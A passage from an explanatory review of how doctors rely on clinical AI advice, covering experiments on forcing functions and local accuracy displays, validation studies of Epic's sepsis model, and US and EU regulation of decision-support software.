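People may also stick to an answer once they have given it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players agreed on answers in teams before seeing suggestions from two AIs. Overall, the teams missed a correct suggestion in only 3.9 percent of opportunities and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7 percent. But when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion from the other 64.5 percent of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12 percent more likely to abandon a wrong answer, which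 fits the idea that people need something they can check. No team saw the AIs' answers first, so the experiment can't show how much of their reluctance to switch came from answering first.

### Pauses and other forcing functions

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision to make the person think more carefully. Medicine used such interruptions before AI, such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requests to explicitly rule out an alternative.

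Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 lay people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others used one of three forcing designs:

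- They answered first and could then revise their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The three designs had similar effects, so the table combines them. It covers only the first step, picking the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
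| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, but participants still did much worse on meals the AI got wrong than people without AI did. Overall accuracy hardly changed. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, accuracy on the rest works out to about 72 percent with immediate explanations and 67 percent with forcing. The forcing designs therefore seem to have led participants to reject more bad advice but also to use less good advice. That could be worthwhile in medicine if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than ignoring a right one.

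Participants tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit depended partly on personality. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the forcing designs raised accuracy when the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy mental effort. Among the others, accuracy rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved significantly at choosing the ingredient alone.

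Buçinca and colleagues used meals in their experiment because clinicians are hard to recruit, and later evidence from a clinical task is discouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among participants who disliked mental effort. *From Confidence to Checking* (Farahmandazad and Yoo, 2026) proposes an experiment to test whether a diagnostic AI's interface can prompt clinicians to monitor the AI and improve their accuracy.

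A pause can also slow doctors down considerably. In a study by Kayser and colleagues, doctors and students took 36 seconds to read each chest X-ray without explanations, so a 30-second wait could nearly double the time unless they used it to study the image. Doctors might find it harder to give a written reason without thinking than to wait through a pause, but Buçinca and colleagues didn't test written reasons, and a busy doctor could paste in the same sentence every time.

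### How the system did on similar cases

Local reliability information shows a doctor how often the AI is right in cases like the present one. An AI that is right 80 percent of the time overall may be right in 95 percent of routine cases and 60 percent of unusual ones. With this information, a doctor who is right in 75 percent of cases could follow the AI on routine cases and be more sceptical of it on unusual ones.

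*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) recommends this approach for physicians, based on an experiment with 272 participants in which showing accuracy on similar cases improved decisions but showing overall accuracy did not. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), who first reported the experiment in *Beyond Predictions*, recruited US adults online rather than physicians and asked them to guess whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. They chose this task partly because, unlike medical diagnosis, it needs no expert knowledge.

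Behzad and colleagues produced the local figures by training a decision tree to predict when the main model would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups by features such as education and working hours, and the screen showed how often the model had been right for the relevant group. Each participant made 40 decisions, and the model was right in 32 of them.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions (percent) |
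|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0 |
| Prediction only | 79.0 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6 |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5 |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and slightly better than the model alone. But the effects were small. Showing local accuracy added 2.5 points, or one decision in 40, compared with showing only the prediction, and this difference could be due to chance. Ordinary confidence scores did at least as well, but they may not help on every task. In an experiment with puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no significant benefit from adding probabilities, explanations or heat maps to the AI's prediction.

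Local figures help only when they are not misleading. Behzad and colleagues chose eight model errors, four with a low local figure and four with a misleadingly high one. Compared with seeing only the prediction, participants' odds of following the wrong advice fell by about 45 percent when the figure was low and almost doubled when it was high. *Beyond Confidence Scores* states that local information was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results support this only in comparison with confidence scores, which nearly tripled the odds, and the difference between the two displays was not significant.

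Fok and Weld would probably not blame the participants who followed a misleadingly high figure. They argue that reliance is appropriate when a person follows the AI because it is more likely to be right, even if it turns out to be wrong. This standard is fairer to the doctor than judging each decision by its outcome, but it depends heavily on the quality of the local figures.

Reading one more number takes a doctor little time. The hospital does most of the work, because it has to collect outcomes and decide which patients count as similar. Small groups give unreliable figures. If the AI was right for 16 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. Participants in the income experiment also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which doctors seldom do.

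A design can also show the similar cases themselves. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) found that people predicted an image classifier's mistakes better when they saw the images it treated as most similar to the picture being classified. However, those images may also have influenced how people classified that picture themselves.

### Tools that let doctors question a prediction

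Interactive tools let doctors choose which evidence to examine. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested one called AICare at three hospital sites in China. It plots a patient's estimated risk over successive visits and lists the factors behind the latest estimate. Doctors can click on a factor to add its history to the plot, and a language model summarises the findings.

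The 16 participants worked in nephrology (kidney medicine) or obstetrics and included two nurses, two medical students and an intern. The nephrology staff estimated whether dialysis patients would die within a year, and the obstetricians estimated the risk of premature birth. Each participant judged five cases with AICare and five with a plain record of the same data, in varying order.

| | Participants | Plain record | AICare |
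|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 |
| Accuracy | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Seconds per case | 12 | 113 | 118 |

Only the changes in workload and confidence were statistically significant. The participants gave 29 right answers out of 40 instead of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They became more confident, but there is no clear evidence that they became more accurate.

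Screen recordings showed that nine senior clinicians examined points on the risk curve more than three times as often as three juniors did. The seniors also took slightly longer with the tool than without it. Zhu and colleagues interpret the more frequent examination as experts testing the AI's logic, but the seniors may have been trying to understand the curve. The model was wrong on two of the ten cases used to measure accuracy, so each participant would have seen about one wrong prediction with the tool, which is too few to show whether those who examined more points caught more mistakes.

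The interviews give a better example of successful checking. A chief physician noticed that the language model had listed a digestive disease as a risk factor, although the patient's record showed a zero for it. This mistake was easy to verify because the physician only had to compare one statement with one entry. Other complaints were harder to settle. Another chief physician distrusted the tool because it gave weight to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, against conventional knowledge. The physician could see the weight but couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or found a real pattern.

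AICare lets doctors view the inputs but not change them. Zhu and colleagues plan to let clinicians alter a laboratory value and see how the estimated risk changes. Doctors could then run small experiments on the model, as auditors do. They might find, for example, that a dangerous potassium level barely changes the estimate. Each experiment would take time, however, and an estimate that changes sensibly in every experiment could still be wrong for the patient.

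## Should trust rest on inspection or on testing, and what does the law require?

A doctor who checks an AI's output learns about one patient, whereas researchers who test the AI on thousands of patients learn how often it is right, even if they don't know how it works. Since about 2019, philosophers and medical researchers have disagreed over which kind of evidence should justify relying on a system. The answer matters to regulators because they decide what developers must prove before selling a system and what developers can leave to the doctor.

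### The case for testing

In 2021, the researchers Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current explanation methods can't justify trusting an AI's advice about an individual patient. They said the methods fail in ways doctors can't see, and doctors fill the gaps with their own medical interpretations. They recommend thorough validation instead, including on patients from other hospitals, but still see a use for explanations when developers or auditors study a model's general behaviour.

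The evidence on faithfulness supports their argument, as does the experiment in which heat maps failed to keep biased models from misleading clinicians. But the argument doesn't cover every kind of reason an AI can give. If a warning about two drugs links to the drug label, the doctor can confirm the interaction without trusting the AI, and that check justifies the single decision.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* applies a similar argument to regulation. Many AI devices that US regulators have cleared are black boxes, so a legal requirement to explain their outputs would currently mean adding post-hoc explanations, with all their weaknesses.

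The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that demanding explanations would hold AI to a standard that medicine doesn't meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice", and concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is incomplete.

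If AI is to earn trust the way lithium did, developers need to show that patients do better when doctors use it, and in more than one hospital. Researchers tested lithium by giving it to patients and recording how they fared. A validation study of an AI model usually tests only whether its predictions come true, and a sepsis score could predict perfectly without helping anyone if doctors had already started treatment. Results from one hospital may also not hold in another, because a model's output depends on how local staff record their data, whereas a lithium tablet is the same everywhere.

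Some critics answer the charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that a less accurate model might save more lives if doctors understand it, because patients benefit only from what doctors do with a prediction. Suppose a black box could correct 10 of a doctor's mistakes in 100 cases, and a simpler model could correct 8. If the doctor accepts half of the black box's corrections and three quarters of the simpler model's, the black box improves 5 decisions and the simpler model improves 6. This is possible, but it assumes that doctors accept more good advice from a model they understand. In the sepsis experiments, explanations hardly changed what doctors prescribed.

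*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) develops the case for testing into a theory called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor can justifiably believe an output if the process behind it reliably gives correct results, even if nobody can follow that process. Evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm, such as from validation studies and the system's track record.

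Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools can't supply this justification. If a second program presents a mole's size, shape and colour as the reasons for an opaque skin cancer classifier's diagnosis, the doctor has to believe that the program describes the classifier correctly. If the second program is opaque too, the doctor faces the same problem with it.

This objection doesn't apply to a risk score that a doctor can add up by hand. It is also weaker against post-hoc explanations than Durán and Jongsma suggest. By their own standard, a doctor doesn't need to see inside the program that generates the explanation if there is good evidence that it describes models reliably. Faithfulness tests can provide that evidence. Many explanation methods have done badly on these tests, which is a better reason to distrust them than their opacity.

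Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable output doesn't settle what a doctor should do. A model may correctly predict that surgery would give a patient six more months, but the patient may prefer to spend their remaining time at home. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, because a doctor can be justified in believing an output without being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, list this among the concerns that several commentators shared.

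Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* offers a more practical criterion, that opacity is a problem to the extent that it prevents hospitals from making sure a model works for new patients, or doctors from making good decisions with it. The history of one widely used model shows how hard it can be to make sure a model works for new patients.

### What tests of Epic's sepsis model found

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

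The model's score reached the alert threshold in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis and missed the other 1,709. About 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of those 843 patients, so about one in 38 alerts identified a patient with sepsis whom staff had been slow to treat.

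Epic disputed the study and argued that staff might otherwise have missed those 183 patients (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). That would be a benefit if staff had time to follow up all the other alerts.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that, for its figures, Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not clinically meaningful. In effect, Epic had built the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and they sometimes miss it.

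*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a model's test result depends on which predictions count. The study applied three rules for counting predictions to the same model at one hospital, using 77,582 stays.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
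| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

By the strictest rule, the model did slightly worse than a coin toss. It had less data that early, which may explain part of the drop. But it also used clinicians' actions as evidence. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the model's score rises at 12.20, and the patient meets the criteria at 12.55. The second rule counts this as a successful early warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. The timing is typical, since the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria.

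Inspection could have helped here. The first model's inputs included antibiotics, and a doctor who saw them listed might well have asked whether the score was just repeating what the ward staff already knew. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted this repetition in the model's favor. To find out how much it mattered, the researchers then had to design a test specifically for it.

Results differed at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first model gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Its warnings were therefore likely to be least reliable at the hospitals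 that needed them most.

### What Epic changed, and how long the next test took

Epic told a trade publication that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared. Corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. It also began recommending training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use.

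Epic released the second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had first adjusted it to their own patients. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues chose the cutoff score at each one that would flag 60 percent of the patients who developed sepsis.

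| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to flag 60% of sepsis patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site; the old one's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did nearly as well, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. It therefore seems to depend much less on what doctors have already noticed.

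The second row shows why each hospital has to run its own test. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the patients a threshold of 14 catches. A doctor can't correct for this at the bedside, because a score of 20 means something different in each hospital.

The last row is easy to overlook. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these were 30 percent of all sepsis patients. The model flagged 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent, or about 42 percent of everyone with sepsis.

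False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The study wasn't designed to show whether the model saves lives.

Independent evidence came late for both versions. Hospitals used the first for about three years before the Michigan results appeared, and Wong and colleagues published the first multicentre test of the second about three and a half years after its release. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were already using the second version and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. Basing trust on testing doesn't protect patients if hospitals can use a system before the tests are finished.

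### Monitoring after installation

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that high accuracy on old records doesn't show that a diagnostic tool is useful. They call for external tests, tests on new patients as they arrive, studies of the effect on care, and monitoring after a hospital installs the tool.

Surveillance is harder than repeating the original test, because the model can change the outcome that researchers use to judge it. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, which are laboratory tests for infection. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, a patient without sepsis may be recorded as having it, and the alert will look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which makes a large error of this kind less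 likely. Conversely, a correct alert will look false if it leads to treatment that prevents sepsis.

Detecting a decline in performance takes even longer when a model raises few alerts. Suppose 25 percent of a model's alerts are right, and the share falls to 15 percent after a change in the hospital's patients. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop by the usual statistical standard, the hospital needs about 250 alerts from before the change and 250 from after it. A busy sepsis model produces 250 alerts in a few weeks, but a model for a rare disease that raises two a week would need more than two years.

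### What good test results leave open

Even in a large and recent test, a good average can hide poor results for unusual patients. Suppose a model is right for 95 percent of 1,000 patients, but for only 57 percent of the 50 who have had an organ transplant. Testers can report results for transplant patients separately if they think of it. But to measure the 57 percent to within 10 points, they would need about 95 transplant patients, which means testing nearly 1,900 patients overall.

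An explanation may not help, because a chart of influential inputs can't show what the model leaves out. The doctor needs a complete list of the model's inputs to notice what is missing. Developers can provide this list for any model that uses records, however opaque its calculation is, and unlike a heat map, the list can't misrepresent how the model reached its result.

A doctor may also have to justify a decision to the patient. Some ethicists argue that doctors who can't explain a recommendation give less respectful care, and that they should use black boxes only for patients in desperate situations or when they can confirm the output independently. London's examples suggest that evidence of past results can partly answer this objection. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't explain exactly how it works, but can say what happened to earlier patients who took it. A doctor can justify using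 a well-tested AI in the same way.

Contesting a decision takes more than evidence of overall accuracy. Suppose an AI gives a patient low priority for a scan because the record wrongly lists an earlier scan as normal. Evidence that the system is right for 95 percent of patients won't help this patient find the mistake. The patient or their doctor needs to see the data the system used, and preferably a faithful account of which entries affected the result. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations against their critics while acknowledging the debate about how reliable the methods are. Their defence is strongest for uses like this one, where someone is looking for a specific error and can check the record.

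### A proposal to stop explaining black boxes

Afroogh, Ghassemi and colleagues want the field to stop using post-hoc explanation to win users' trust. They list 13 problems with it, including two paradoxes and five false assumptions. They don't criticize inherently interpretable models or developers' use of explanation tools to find bugs.

The alternative proposed by Afroogh and colleagues centres on verification. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, using protocols that a scientific community has agreed on. They would then certify how well the system performs, but not why it produces its outputs. Afroogh and colleagues also propose systems designed for particular groups of users, and technical research on the inside of models that isn't presented as an explanation of the world.

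They distinguish trust, a psychological confidence that may come from familiarity, from reliance, which is based on consistent and verifiable performance. Certification is supposed to support reliance. Clinicians already depend on institutions to check their blood tests and scanners in a similar way, and with certification, hurried doctors don't have to audit the AI themselves.

The Epic case shows that the protocols would have to specify which predictions count. A certifier who accepted all predictions up to discharge would have certified an AUROC of 0.87, while one who excluded those made after treatment began would have found 0.47. Both figures are correct, and deciding which one matters to patients takes knowledge of how doctors treat sepsis and of the model's inputs. A certificate would also need an expiry date and a list of the hospitals it covers. Afroogh and colleagues make their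 case in a position paper, and whether certified systems would lead to better decisions than explained ones has yet to be tested.

### US law treats inspection as an alternative to regulation

In the United States, software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, it has to meet four criteria:

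- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
- It uses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports the judgement of a health professional without replacing it.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

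Image classifiers fail the first criterion, so they remain devices even if they come with explanations. For many risk scores and treatment recommenders, device status depends on the fourth criterion. If a doctor can inspect the basis of the advice, the developer may not have to prove to the regulator that the advice is good.

The FDA's current guidance, reissued on 29 January 2026, describes what a doctor should be able to review. The developer should state the intended patients and the required inputs, and explain in plain language how it built and validated the software, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. For alerts about drug interactions, the guidance suggests a direct link to a trusted source. Most of this is documentation and test results, so the "basis" a doctor reviews is largely evidence that someone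 else has collected. The guidance recommends explaining how the logic applied to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to a guideline, but it doesn't require heat maps or feature attributions.

The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. In its guidance, the FDA warns that urgency worsens automation bias, which it says includes failing to act because the software gave no advice. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from a few ordinary measurements, but it would regulate the same software if the prediction covered the next 24 hours.

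Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), slides from a March briefing. An alert like the one from Epic's model fits that description, although the guidance isn't legally binding. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. A lot of hospital medicine falls between a warning about the next 24 hours, which counts, and a one-year forecast, which doesn't.

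The concern about urgency is reasonable, but the guidance cites only one source for it, a conference paper from 2004. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another law firm, criticises the guidance for relying on so little evidence. Newer experiments suggest that the FDA may be too optimistic about decisions that aren't urgent. The clinicians who accepted predictions from biased models were working through written cases online, with no patient waiting, so having time to review advice evidently doesn't mean that a doctor will find what is wrong with it.

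Regulators also judge what the software is intended to enable. Under the guidance, developers may sometimes need to run usability tests, but there is no standard for how many errors doctors must catch when they review the basis for the software's recommendations. A developer could supply every recommended document and still sell a tool whose mistakes most doctors accept.

Two changes in 2026 make the exemption easier to get. The FDA normally expects software to give a list of options, but it now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* reports that the FDA also softened its transparency requirements, so a summary of the method need only be detailed enough for the intended user to understand the basis of the advice. Shorter summaries may well be more useful to doctors. A single recommendation is riskier, because if the software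 wrongly excludes the other options, the doctor sees no alternative that might prompt them to reconsider.

### Transparency rules in the US and the EU

A separate US rule covers companies that sell certified electronic record systems. Since January 2025, those that supply predictive tools have had to give users a standard set of facts about each tool, including what data the developer trained it on and how it performed in any external validation. Developers must disclose whether external validation took place, but the rule doesn't require them to carry it out. In December 2025, the health department proposed abolishing these "model card" requirements as part of wider deregulation.

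The European Union doesn't offer developers the same choice between inspection and regulation. Its AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a medical device and needs outside certification, and developers of such systems must meet requirements for both testing and transparency. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Awareness of the bias may not help much by itself, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output.

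Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers only listed uses, including emergency triage and access to public healthcare. Most diagnostic software isn't on that list and counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, so a patient with an AI-assisted cancer diagnosis would usually have to rely on data protection law or ordinary medical law for an explanation. The Act doesn't define what makes an explanation meaningful in a clinic, so a hospital could offer a faithful chart that the patient can't read or a readable account that misdescribes the model.

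Under the original timetable, the high-risk requirements were to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

### How jurors judge doctors who follow or override AI

Legal risk also affects whether doctors override an AI. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment in which about 2,000 US adults read about a doctor who had received AI advice on a drug dose. The patient came to harm in every version. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose. Following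 an AI may therefore carry less legal risk than many doctors fear.

Overriding an AI can be legally riskier for a doctor than agreeing with it. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, US adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 percent sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with about 50 percent if the AI had missed it too. Fewer sided with the patient when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

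Participants in both experiments read short summaries instead of hearing from lawyers and expert witnesses, and they didn't deliberate as a jury would. But if real jurors judge as the participants did, doctors have a reason to follow an AI even when their own judgement is better. At the threshold Michigan used for Epic's first model, a doctor who examined a flagged patient and found no sepsis would have been right about seven times out of eight, but a court would hear only about the cases where the doctor was wrong.
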